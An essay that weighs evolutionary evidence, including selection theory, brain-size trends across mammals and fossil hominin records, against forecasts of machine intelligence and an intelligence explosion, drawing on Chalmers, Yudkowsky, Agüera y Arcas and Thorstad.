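# Does evolutionary reasoning support forecasts of continued growth in intelligence?

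## What would be forecast, and how evolution could be evidence for it

Over several hundred million years, natural selection turned simple nervous systems into brains that can do mathematics and build computers. Many people who forecast that intelligence will keep growing, especially in machines, treat this history as evidence. Critics answer that evolution has no direction, that it optimises no single quantity, and that each animal's mind fits the problems of its own way of life. Which side has the stronger case depends partly on what is being forecast, and "growth in intelligence" can refer to at least three different forecasts.

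One forecast is that people in the distant future will inherit more mental ability than people do now, just as later hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line) had more of it than earlier ones. Gains from schooling or better food do not count. Another forecast is that engineers can build machines as capable as people. The most ambitious is that machines will then keep improving until they are far more capable than people.

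In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) labelled three levels of forecast machine intelligence. He defined AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

None of these forecasts entails the others. If human brains stopped improving fifty thousand years ago, a machine that matches them would be no harder to build, and such a machine could match them and never improve further. "Matching" also needs defining, because software passed human performance in many fields years ago. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) made that point in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* and so reserved "human-level" for systems that equal or exceed people in virtually every domain of interest.

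### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection requires only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1978 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes: individuals of a species differ from one another, offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they raise more cubs. The cubs inherit the long legs, and after enough generations most wolves have them. Darwin compared this to the work of people who breed dogs or pigeons, but unlike a breeder, natural selection has no goal that determines which animals become parents. Long legs spread only as long as the wolves that have them raise more cubs than other wolves do.

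The relevant quantity is fitness, which biologists define as an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Fitness is not the same as strength or health, let alone intelligence. *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution* (2024) illustrates this with a classroom fable about a mighty lion who dominates his pride and lives long but is sterile. His fitness is zero, lower than that of the timid lion who mates without his knowledge.

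In the simplest models the arithmetic is short. Let a type make up a fraction p of the population, let w be its fitness relative to the other types, and let w̄ be the population's average. In the next generation its expected fraction is

p′ = p × w / w̄

A type with higher relative fitness, meaning that it leaves more offspring than the rest of its population, tends to spread until it has taken over. For example, a type that starts at 10 per cent of the population and leaves 20 per cent more offspring than the rest will make up about 11.8 per cent one generation later (0.10 × 1.2 / 1.02). Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* that relative fitness cannot be compared across populations, so in this sense a human is neither fitter nor less fit than a beetle. Absolute fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring, does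 not rise for long either, because a successful type crowds its environment and its growth slows. A billion years of selection have therefore not produced a long-term rise in fitness that a forecaster could extrapolate. If something has been rising, it is a trait, and the forecaster has to specify which one.

### The breeder's equation

A trait is a characteristic that varies between individuals and that one can measure, such as height, brain mass or a test score. For a single trait, the standard tool for predicting the effect of selection is the breeder's equation:

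R = h²S

Here S, the selection differential, is the difference between the trait's average among the individuals who become parents and its average in the whole population. R, the response to selection, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. h², the heritability, is the share of the trait's variation, in a given population and environment, that comes from additive genetic differences. Additive gene effects sum, so they pass predictably from parent to child.

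Suppose a population averages 100 on some trait, the members who become parents average 110, and heritability is 0.5. Then S is 10, R is 5, and the offspring average 105. The other half of the parents' advantage disappears because it came from luck, upbringing or gene combinations that reproduction breaks up. Real responses can be much smaller. In *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* (2019), biologists with 45 years of records on a red deer population found that females who calved early had more offspring. The selection differential was 1.37 days and the heritability was 0.17, so the biologists expected calving to move earlier by only about a quarter of a day per generation.

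The equation strictly holds for only one generation, because selection changes how common each gene is, and that changes the variation on which h² depends. Hill (2010) explains in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* that predicting later generations formally requires knowing the effect and frequency of every gene involved. Geneticists get round this by assuming infinitely many genes of infinitesimal effect. Hill calls this assumption biologically unrealistic, but it has worked well for dairy cattle. *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability* (2023) also emphasises that a trait's heritability is specific to a particular population at a particular time, rather than fixed for a species.

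More important for forecasting, S can be zero or negative. If more intelligent people have no more surviving children than others, selection will not raise intelligence, however heritable it is. A forecast that natural selection will raise human intelligence therefore needs evidence about who has children, as well as evidence that genes affect intelligence.

### What people measure when they measure intelligence

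No single test works on a mouse, a physicist and a chess program. Researchers use different measures for each, and using the word "intelligence" for all three makes those differences easy to miss.

The traditional measure across species is relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain mass with what one would expect for its body mass. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons Across but Not Within* (2025) credits Jerison with the reasoning that larger bodies require larger brains to run them, so any cognitive advantage should come from brain mass beyond that requirement. Brain size can also be estimated from fossils, because the growing brain leaves an imprint on the inside of the skull. *From fossils to mind* (2023) describes how researchers estimate brain volume from casts of that space. Humans rank first on relative brain size, but *One Biology and the Status of Humans*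 (2025) notes that some animals have larger brains outright and others have brains that make up a larger share of their body mass. The same paper warns that brain size, however it is expressed, has no simple relation to what a brain can do.

Many neuroscientists now prefer to count neurons. The anatomical study *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) treats the number of neurons in the pallium, the part of the brain that includes the mammalian cortex, as the best anatomical correlate of cognitive capacity yet known. The whale it examined had an enormous brain but only about a third as many cortical neurons as a gorilla or an orangutan, which would place its expected abilities between those of monkeys and great apes. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025), however, argues that the evidence linking raw neuron counts to cognitive capacity is ambiguous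 even in primates. It argues that comparisons within species are also mixed, since guppies bred for larger brains seem to show the link but laboratory mice do not.

Psychologists measure human intelligence with test scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor, or g, summarises that tendency statistically. Researchers still dispute whether g is a real property of minds or an artefact of the statistics. An IQ score ranks a person against a reference sample and has no true zero, so "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on that scale. The usual measure for AI is its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks.

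These measures are only loosely linked. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and g among people. That corresponds to about 9 per cent of the variation in g, and childhood nutrition may explain part of the correlation. The links are weaker still when comparing people with machines, since abilities that go together in humans need not go together in software.

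Even on one measure, whether growth looks exponential can depend on the choice of units. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) observes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains on measures such as chess rating, and he concludes that intelligence lags far behind hardware. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so the same programs improved exponentially when measured in odds. Chalmers concedes that almost any scale on which intelligence explodes can be rescaled so that it does not. He suggests dropping the general term "intelligence" where necessary and asking about a specific capacity, such as the ability to write programs. That seems right, and it means that anyone who reasons from evolution has to show that the capacity that grew in the fossil record is the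 one being forecast.

### Four inferences from evolution

People get from evolution to a forecast in several ways, and the routes differ in what they take from the record.

An existence proof takes only the bare fact that human minds evolved. Blind selection produced them, so engineers can produce something equivalent.

Trend extrapolation assumes that a rising curve will continue. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, lists perhaps four shifts to faster growth, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He concludes from their spacing that another shift may be due, after which the doubling time would be between a week and a month. The list begins with brains and ends with economic output, so it is hardly a record of intelligence itself. Yudkowsky objects that a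 trend is stable only if its causes are stable, and that minds able to improve themselves would change those causes.

Inference about returns is based on how hard each further improvement was to get. If hominin brains kept improving at a steady rate under steady selection, then improvements were presumably not becoming much scarcer, and designers should not expect progress to become suddenly much harder just above the human level. Cognitive returns are the gain in problem-solving ability from a further unit of brain, computing power or design effort, while fitness returns are the gain in reproductive success from a further unit of problem-solving ability. A brain grows under selection only if both are high enough to outweigh the disadvantages of growth. This complicates the inference, because an engineer with a budget needs only the cognitive returns, and the fossil record does not show the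 two separately.

Inference about headroom concerns the distance between present human ability and the best that is physically possible. In *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted on organism.earth, Bostrom writes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", since the first species to cross that threshold is unlikely to be far above it. Yudkowsky adds that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and pass signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Even if there is headroom, small improvements may lead only to a local peak, a design that every small change makes worse although better designs exist.

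### The existence proof and its limits

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the case for machine intelligence to the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and he argued that brains likewise show that machine intelligence is possible. Chalmers gives the argument two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. The second is that if evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long, by which he means within centuries. The second premise is supported by the fact that engineers can plan ahead, which evolution cannot do.

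Shulman and Bostrom question that second premise. On one reading, the success of a blind process shows that the problem is not very hard, so engineers will probably solve it. But inferring "not extremely hard for engineers" from "not hard for evolution" requires evidence about engineers, which evolution cannot provide. Someone optimistic enough about engineers would not need the evolutionary argument.

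On the other reading, people could rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer managed 10¹⁶. Engineers could select for intelligence directly and skip much of what evolution had to do, such as inventing cell metabolism or fighting parasites. Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for deciding whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5 orders of magnitude or 25. Both readings also assume that human-level intelligence was not a fluke, which is difficult to check because only places where observers evolved contain anyone to examine the evidence (an observer selection effect).

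These doubts are mostly about the timetable. The existence proof is hard to reject as an argument that human-level intelligence can arise from ordinary physical parts without a designer.

The proof from evolution covers intelligence only up to the level of the most capable human, because evolution on Earth has produced no AI+ and no biological equivalent. Similarly, birds showed that flight was possible, but not whether an aircraft could break the sound barrier.

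Chalmers uses the evolutionary argument for AI, but different arguments for AI+ and AI++. He argues that AI+ will follow if the method that produced AI is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction already makes human-level minds, but it is not obviously extendible, because improving how people conceive does not make their children more intelligent. Brain emulation, the close simulation of a particular brain, is not obviously extendible either, since past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. He expects programming and machine learning to be extendible, largely on evidence from the history of software, where people have been able to improve almost every program yet written. For AI++ he relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases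 in the ability to design intelligent systems. He illustrates it with the gap between Alan Turing and an average person. He later uses biological evolution as evidence that there is room for intelligence above the human level, since it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the upper limit.

Thorstad treats the two machine forecasts separately. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but rejects the explosion that is supposed to follow. He objects that the Turing example samples the growth curve at a single early point, when easy discoveries remained, whereas the forecast needs fast growth to continue across several orders of magnitude. The existence proof is not evidence against his view, so an evolutionary case for that kind of growth would have to come from the trend, the returns or the headroom.

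## The view that evolution tends towards greater intelligence

A trend supports a forecast only if something keeps it going. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google who founded its Paradigms of Intelligence research group, gives the most developed recent account of what that might be. In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) treats intelligence in molecules, organisms, societies and AI within a single theory, and argues that evolution inevitably produced the conscious mind. If he is right about the mechanism, the cause of the growth in intelligence is still operating, and machines are its latest product.

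### From replicators to AI

This view starts from the claim that living things literally compute. *AI Is Evolving*, by Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann. By 1951 he had worked out that, to reproduce, a complex organism would need instructions for building itself, a machine to carry them out, and a way to copy them for its offspring. A universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, has the same requirements. Two years later biologists discovered the structure of DNA, which fits von Neumann's description.

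Things that repair or copy themselves last while everything else wears away, so self-copying things accumulate. They can also join together. On this account, molecules combined into self-sustaining chemical cycles, and the cycles combined with fatty membranes to form cells. Bacteria and archaea then combined to form the more complex cells of animals and plants, and those cells combined to form bodies. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called such events major evolutionary transitions, in which formerly independent units became parts of a larger one and could no longer survive and reproduce alone.

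Agüera y Arcas adds that each merger joins computers that then run in parallel, so the whole can compute more than its parts could. The human brain, with about 86 billion neurons working at once, is the result of many mergers since the first cell. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, he told an audience in 2025 that mutation and natural selection explain only part of evolution, and that merging is what makes it creative.

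Social life also creates pressure for greater intelligence, because an animal that cooperates with others, or deceives them, has to model what they know and want while they model it in return. In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, Agüera y Arcas attributes the growth of brains in bats, birds, whales, dolphins and primates to this pressure. Among primates, species with larger groups tend to have larger brains. Larger brains also make even larger groups possible, which makes the modelling harder. Eventually the group can do things that no member could do alone, such as transplant organs or go to the moon.

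In a public conversation with Bratton, published as *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas says that the merger of human and machine intelligence amounts to a ninth major transition. He also expects transitions to come faster and faster, because each combination becomes a part that can be combined again. For example, people could make spears only once they had stone points to tie onto sticks.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument about acceleration in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He held that evolution uses the products of each stage to build the next, first in biology and then in technology, so that progress speeds up until machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the picture of one giant mind improving itself, citing Kurzweil's book as a source for it. They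 argue that every earlier jump in intelligence came from a new kind of group, and they expect the next to come from societies of people and AI agents. As an example, they describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, and they write that the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

That forecast is about groups, whereas Chalmers's levels compare a machine with individual people, so the intelligence of groups could grow a great deal without producing AI++. Evans and colleagues also deny that intelligence is a single quantity, which makes it harder to say what has been growing.

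The acceleration is also difficult to check. When Bratton asked what counts as a transition, Agüera y Arcas said it depends on how big a deal it is on a planetary scale, and suggested that the Industrial Revolution was perhaps a bigger deal than termites. A list made by that standard will tend to over-represent recent events, because people know them in more detail and care about them more.

### Self-copying programs from random code

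The account has an experiment behind it. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. They treated each string as a program in a minimal language in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The instructions move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte, and loop. In each round the computer paired strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for a limited number of steps, then split it and returned both halves to the soup. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other. The researchers set no goal and didn't score the programs.

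Almost nothing happened at first, but in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing the soup's contents, since many copies of one program compress far better than random bytes.

They also tried to find out where the copiers came from. When they planted one hand-written copier, it took over within 128 rounds in 22 per cent of runs. Without a planted copier, only 3 in 1,000 runs showed a takeover by then, so copiers present by chance in the starting soup were not the main source. Switching off random mutation made little difference. They concluded that the copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

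The result depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, nearly every run produced a takeover within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the team never saw a takeover, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ copier they could write by hand was 60 bytes long, but a variant that allowed a 25-byte copier also produced none.

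Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), a notice for one of his lectures, presents these experiments as evidence that digital life evolves through merging rather than through random mutation and selection. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from his own group that he co-authored, weakens that reading. It used a new detector that spots the first individual copier, well before any takeover. The interacting soup went through about 5 million programs on average before a copier appeared, compared with about 29 million for strings generated completely at random. But when the researchers adjusted the random generator so that half the bytes were instructions, it needed only 450,000, and a further small adjustment reduced that to 94,000.

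They then blocked merging, which they defined as copying a run of bytes that had not been copied together before. Copiers still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but no longer took over the soup. So merging helped copiers spread but was not needed to produce them. Knierim and colleagues still believe living things benefit greatly from recombining their genes, but they no longer consider the soup an effective model of that process.

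The experiments are still good evidence that self-copying can start without a designer or a goal, at least where the simplest copier is short enough. This is relevant to the origin of life, but it is much weaker evidence about intelligence, because the programs were good only at copying bytes. In one set of Forth runs, the copiers kept changing but stayed broadly similar, and the shortest ones were very stable once they appeared.

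### Passive and driven trends

Even without a mechanism, the historical record seems to favour Agüera y Arcas. A billion years ago there were no brains, 500 million years ago there were only small ones, and now there are human ones. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained such patterns without assuming any tendency towards complexity. Life began about as simple as it can be, so it could stay that simple or become more complex, but it could hardly become simpler. Random change alone would therefore make some lineages more complex, a pattern called a passive trend.

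In a small example, sixteen lineages start at level 0, which means having no brain, so none can go lower. At each step, half the lineages at each level move up one level and half move down one, except that the half that would move down from level 0 stay there.

| Steps taken | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
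| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.19 | 4 |

Both the average and the maximum rise, although a lineage away from the wall is as likely to fall as to rise. Without the wall, the maximum would still rise, but the average would stay at zero because as many lineages would drift below the starting point as above it. Someone who followed only the highest lineage would see steady progress, but the bottom level still has the most lineages, much as most living things are still microbes.

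The growth also slows. With 1,000 lineages moving at random under the same rule, the average after 100 steps is about 7.5 and the highest lineage is usually a little above level 30. After 400 steps, the average is about 15.5 and the highest is usually in the 60s. Roughly doubling the level therefore takes four times as many steps. A passive trend is poor support for a forecast of rapid growth, even if the trend never stops.

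In a driven trend, by contrast, lineages are more likely to rise than to fall wherever they are. In 1994, the biologist Daniel McShea proposed three ways to distinguish driven trends from passive ones. The first is to track the minimum, which stays at the wall in a passive trend and tends to rise in a driven one. The second is to compare ancestors with their descendants, well away from the wall, and count increases and decreases. If they are about equal, the trend is not driven. The third is to look at the distribution of a subgroup far from the wall. A wall gives the whole group a long upper tail, but such a subgroup should be roughly symmetrical, so if it also has a long upper tail, that points to a drive.

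Life as a whole does badly on the test of whether the minimum rises. Agüera y Arcas notes this himself when he reassures people that AI will not replace them, saying that "there are still bacteria after there are eukaryotes". We would expect such persistence if the trend were passive. But the test is crude, since a single lineage that stays simple will hold the minimum down even if most others are under pressure to become more complex. The other tests need data on particular groups.

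### Choosing the trait in which humans are extreme

Lineweaver (2007) argues in *Paleontological Tests* that people who see a trend towards intelligence have usually decided in advance, without noticing, which groups and which trait to consider. Lineweaver is an astrophysicist, and he was arguing against colleagues who search for alien radio signals. One of them, Frank Drake, had told him that the fossil record shows brains growing steadily more capable in all varieties of animals.

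The main evidence was a graph by the palaeoneurologist Harry Jerison of the encephalisation quotient, or EQ, over the past 200 million years. EQ measures relative brain size, with the average living mammal set at 1. The line that leads to humans rises steeply. Lineweaver replies that the rise was inevitable, because Jerison chose the trait in which humans are extreme and then plotted its history. Any species with an extreme trait has ancestors in which that trait was less extreme. Lineweaver drew a similar graph of a "nasalization quotient", nose length relative to body length, which rises just as steeply towards the elephant. One could use the same method to argue that evolution tends to shrink the parts of the brain that handle smell, since those parts are very small in humans.

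The human lineage therefore can't serve as evidence of a general tendency, so the evidence has to come from other branches. On Jerison's graph, most of these stay roughly flat after they split from the human line. Lineweaver adds that a single species, such as the dolphin, has its own line on the graph, while groups that contain thousands of species also have only one.

He also treats isolated land masses as repeated experiments. If human-like intelligence were so useful, he argues, animals on separate continents should have evolved it many times, but none did. The biologist Ernst Mayr had earlier made a similar count, finding that only one of more than 28 animal phyla (the main divisions of animals) had produced intelligence, or two if cephalopods such as octopuses qualify.

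But Lineweaver defines human-like intelligence as the ability to build radio telescopes, and a trend towards greater intelligence could be real without meeting such a high standard. South America was an island continent for most of the past 60 million years, and its monkeys split from those of Africa and Asia more than 36 million years ago. Both branches seem to have started with modest brains, and both now include large-brained species that use tools. The South American branch therefore did repeat part of the trend, though it stopped well short of building telescopes.

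### The reply from convergence

Three other branches on Jerison's graph do rise: birds, dolphins, and the hoofed mammals with the carnivores. Biologists call the evolution of the same trait in separate lineages convergence, and it is the best evidence that the trait is generally useful. Lineweaver discounts it here because dolphins and humans shared an ancestor about 85 million years ago that already had a head, a small brain and some 500 million years' worth of genes for adjusting that brain. He argues that two lineages with so much in common will sometimes evolve the same adjustment, and that this reveals little about what evolution would do from a different starting point.

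The palaeontologist Giovanni Mussini has the fullest answer. Mussini, in *Children of time* (2023), collects cases in which animals evolved high general intelligence, social life, tool use and culture:

- The last common ancestor of whales and hippos had an estimated EQ of about 0.47. By roughly 35 million years ago the ancestor of living whales had reached about 1.4, and dolphins now reach 4 to 5. In some dolphin lineages relative brain size grew faster over the past 10 million years than it did in hominins.
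- Crows and their relatives have EQs on a par with those of apes. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, and the designs vary from place to place in ways that suggest stepwise improvement on an ancestral design.
- An early relative of elephants that lived about 35 million years ago had an EQ of about 0.2, and living elephants have roughly ten times that.

Cephalopods are the hardest case for Lineweaver. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates plausibly had no brain, so shared brain anatomy can hardly explain why octopuses solve puzzles. Lineweaver had cited octopuses in support of his own view, remarking that after 600 million years of separate evolution they do not seem close to building radio telescopes. Mussini replies that octopuses have been intelligent for much less time than that. The nautilus, which still has the ancestral shell, has a simple ring-shaped brain, and the vampire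 squid, a distant relative of octopuses, has a small, smooth one. He infers that octopuses evolved elaborate brains well after their ancestors lost their shells. Dolphins are a better example for Lineweaver, since they have had large brains for about 20 million years and have no technology. He admits that an animal that has no hands and lives under water may have no use for a telescope.

Octopuses are also a problem for Agüera y Arcas's view. Some species are more sociable than commonly thought, but Mussini notes that cephalopods share only one of the factors proposed to explain intelligence in mammals and birds, a variable and complex habitat. Even if social life drove the growth of primate brains, it does not seem to be the general cause of intelligence.

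Mussini's main finding is that almost all of these cases fall within the past 100 million years, and most of the vertebrate ones within the past 34 million. He finds no convincing earlier candidates among dinosaurs, flying reptiles or the relatives of early mammals. In one fit to the record, maximum EQ rises exponentially, and the equation implies that it doubles about every 51 million years. This is faster than a simple random walk predicts. The fit warrants caution because it uses living lancelets, lampreys and coelacanths as stand-ins for the earliest animals. It also ends with three species of *Homo*, which again raises the problem of choosing our own trait.

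Mussini explains the speed by keeping the random walk but letting the number of lineages grow exponentially. With more lineages, extreme results turn up sooner and more often, even without general selection for intelligence. This assumes that biodiversity has grown without levelling off, which other palaeontologists dispute. Mussini accepts that if biodiversity did level off, the recent burst would need a special explanation.

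So the strongest form of the reply from convergence relies on a passive trend, though it still supports a kind of optimism. Mussini thinks humans are probably the first species on Earth to build a technological civilisation but are unlikely to be the last. His forecast is about how often clever animals will appear over tens of millions of years, and it is not a reason to expect any particular lineage to become cleverer. Open-ended cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on the last one's improvements, has evolved only once. Biologists disagree about how much weight to put on that single case, and *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) cites tool use in crows and other animals as a reason to doubt that human intelligence is so singular.

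### Brain size across the mammals

A better test would be to follow one large group with a consistent measure and check whether relative brain size tends to rise in all of its branches. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) did this for 1,504 mammal species in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, though they first had to correct the measure.

For a century biologists have described the relation between brain mass and body mass with a power law:

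brain = a × body^b

On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope b. Theorists expected b to be about 0.67 if brains scale with surface area, or 0.75 if they scale with energy use. But the slopes came out differently for different orders of mammals (the large divisions such as rodents, bats or primates), and biologists proposed various special explanations. Venditti and colleagues noticed that orders with larger bodies tended to have shallower slopes, which suggested that the line itself was bent. They added a squared term:

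log(brain) = a + b × log(body) + c × (log(body))²

They estimated c at about −0.019. The slope therefore falls by roughly 0.04 with each tenfold increase in body mass, and is about 44 per cent lower for the largest mammals than for the smallest. This single curve fitted the data much better than a separate straight line for each order. An analysis of 1,182 bird species showed a similar curve. Nobody yet knows the cause. The researchers checked the energy brains use and the efficiency of their wiring, and neither explained the curve.

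Older estimates therefore understated the relative brain size of large animals, so EQ comparisons like those of Jerison and Mussini need redoing. The new curve also gives a fair baseline for testing for trends. Venditti and colleagues used a family tree of the species to estimate how fast relative brain size had changed along each branch, then added up the change along the path from the root to each living species. If the species that had changed most also had the largest brains for their bodies, most of that change must have been upwards.

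Across all mammals together, relative brain size increased over time, as the old Marsh–Lartet rule held. But when each group was allowed its own trend, only three of the ten groups tested had one: rodents, carnivores and, most strongly, primates. The other groups showed no significant trend, even when pooled, so the overall increase was an average produced by a few orders.

Bats and whales are among the groups without a trend, although Agüera y Arcas lists both as examples of brain explosions. Relative brain size in bats has changed about 2.5 times more slowly than the mammalian background rate, possibly because of the demands of flight. For whales, the lack of a trend is compatible with a brain explosion, since brains can grow in a couple of bursts, as Mussini describes, without a sustained rise across the whole group.

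In primates, the trend appears to be driven. Venditti and colleagues find a sustained increase in relative brain size over more than 55 million years. In their reconstruction, brain mass rose along more than 80 per cent of primate branches, while body mass rose along fewer than 65 per cent. This resembles McShea's comparison of ancestors with descendants, but it is not an independent test, because the model used to estimate the ancestral sizes already includes the trends. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed at 23 times the background rate.

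Why primates evolved larger brains is an open question. Venditti and colleagues list social life, diet, extended care by mothers, and hands guided by forward-facing eyes as candidate causes. They cite a 2017 study by DeCasien, Williams and Higham, which found that diet, but not social life, predicts brain size in primates. The feedback loop in Agüera y Arcas's account may be the right explanation for primates, but it is one hypothesis among several.

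### Sutskever's slide

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, presented this relation to AI researchers in a December 2024 lecture, *Ilya Sutskever full talk at NeurIPS 2024 Vancouver 15122024*. He forecast that "pre-training as we know it will end". In pre-training, a language model learns from a huge body of text, and for several years laboratories had improved their models mainly by scaling up this stage. Sutskever thought they were running out of text. To suggest that there would be other ways forward, he showed a graph of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic axes, in which most mammals lay along one line and the hominins along a steeper one. He took this as a hint that biology had found a different kind of scaling, and that AI researchers, who had so far found only one kind, might find another.

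The steep slope of the hominin line is real but easy to misread. The mammal line compares many species of different sizes, while the hominin line mostly follows successive relatives through time, as brains grew a great deal and bodies grew relatively little. If a brain triples while the body becomes 70 per cent heavier, the slope on such a graph is about 2, even though the larger body did not cause the larger brain. A slope of 2 also cannot be a law, because a hominin weighing about 2.7 tonnes would then consist entirely of brain.

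Venditti and colleagues' results partly support the slide. Their analysis confirms that the human branch departs sharply from the common pattern, so the departure is not an artifact of fitting a straight line to curved data. But it continues a trend that started near the origin of primates, long before hominins, so the graph does not show one lineage suddenly switching to a new regime. Since the cause of that trend is unknown, an engineer cannot learn from the graph what to change.

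A further difficulty is that Sutskever's graph has no axis for ability. It relates brain size to body size, whereas a scaling law in AI relates what developers put in, such as computing power or data, to how well the model performs. A steeper line on the graph means more brain for a given body, which might be compared to a company spending a larger share of its budget on computers. The graph doesn't show whether each additional gram of brain added more ability.

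His forecast has still held up well. Laboratories found another way to scale, using reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI had released an early model of this kind three months before the talk, which was better evidence for his conclusion than the hominins were. The slide works as an analogy, illustrating that a pattern seen in one group need not hold in every other group.

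The view that evolution tends towards greater intelligence is only partly right. The highest level of intelligence has risen over several hundred million years, and complex minds have evolved in lineages as distantly related as crows and octopuses. In a few groups, above all the primates, something has pushed relative brain size upwards for a very long time. But there is no sign of a general law, since most groups of mammals show no such push and most of life has never had a brain. To forecast machine intelligence from this record, someone would have to identify what pushed brain size upwards in the exceptional groups and show that it also acts on machines.

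## The view that human evolution shows no diminishing returns to intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky compares the growth in hominin intelligence with the amount of selection that produced it, and finds no sign that improvement became harder as brains got better. This comparison does not require knowing why primate brains grew. He concludes that a machine able to improve its own design could soon far surpass human intelligence, an event that the mathematician I. J. Good named an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

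The conclusion depends on how sharply returns diminish, that is, how much less each further unit of input adds than the one before. Let P be the total selection pressure applied so far and I the intelligence it has produced. Natural selection applies pressure from outside, and if it does so at a steady rate and I rises in proportion to P, then I grows linearly. A self-improving mind applies the pressure itself, so if that pressure is proportional to I, the growth becomes exponential. But if I rises only with the logarithm of P, so that each equal gain needs, say, ten times as much selection as the last, the feedback makes almost no difference and growth still becomes very slow. Yudkowsky calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle", and much of his case against it comes from hominin evolution.

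### Fossil intervals and the cost of a brain

By Yudkowsky's figures, about 3.2 million years passed between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the one before, the later interval should have been much longer than the earlier one. He anticipates the objection that these are just three names in the fossil record and that nobody has shown the two steps were equally large. He replies by pointing to the whole record, including throat shapes, tools, campfires and, above all, brain size. On the graph he cites, brain size rises in a straight or moderately upward-curving line. This is a judgement by eye, and he admits that it is hard to quantify.

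The more original part of his case concerns energy. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to muscle or the immune system. If a unit of energy produced more surviving offspring when used for immunity than for the brain, individuals with slightly smaller brains and better immunity would leave more descendants, and selection would continue this shift until both uses produced the same benefit. In a species near equilibrium, an extra unit of energy therefore adds about the same fitness in every organ.

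Now suppose that a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19 per cent of the body's energy. If the animal would gain nothing from thinking better, its descendants will evolve smaller brains and save the energy. But because thinking now takes less energy, more of it may be worth the energy it uses. Economists call this the Jevons paradox: more efficient lamps can raise a household's total spending on light, because it becomes worthwhile to light more rooms. Yudkowsky argues that hominin brains became more efficient and yet grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He infers that larger brains were still bringing significant cognitive returns, and that better thinking was still bringing significant fitness returns.

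A small model helps to show how much this establishes. Let x be the size of the brain and e its efficiency, so that ex is the effective amount of brain. Let the fitness benefit be A log(ex) and the cost be cx, where A is the value of thinking and c is the cost of running a unit of brain. The best size is then

x = A / c

With logarithmic returns, the best brain size does not depend on efficiency. If returns diminish faster than that, a more efficient brain should be smaller, and if they diminish more slowly, it should be larger. For example, if the benefit rises with the square root of ex, doubling the efficiency doubles the best size. So if efficiency were the only thing that changed, the fourfold growth in brain size would show that returns to size diminished more slowly than logarithmic returns.

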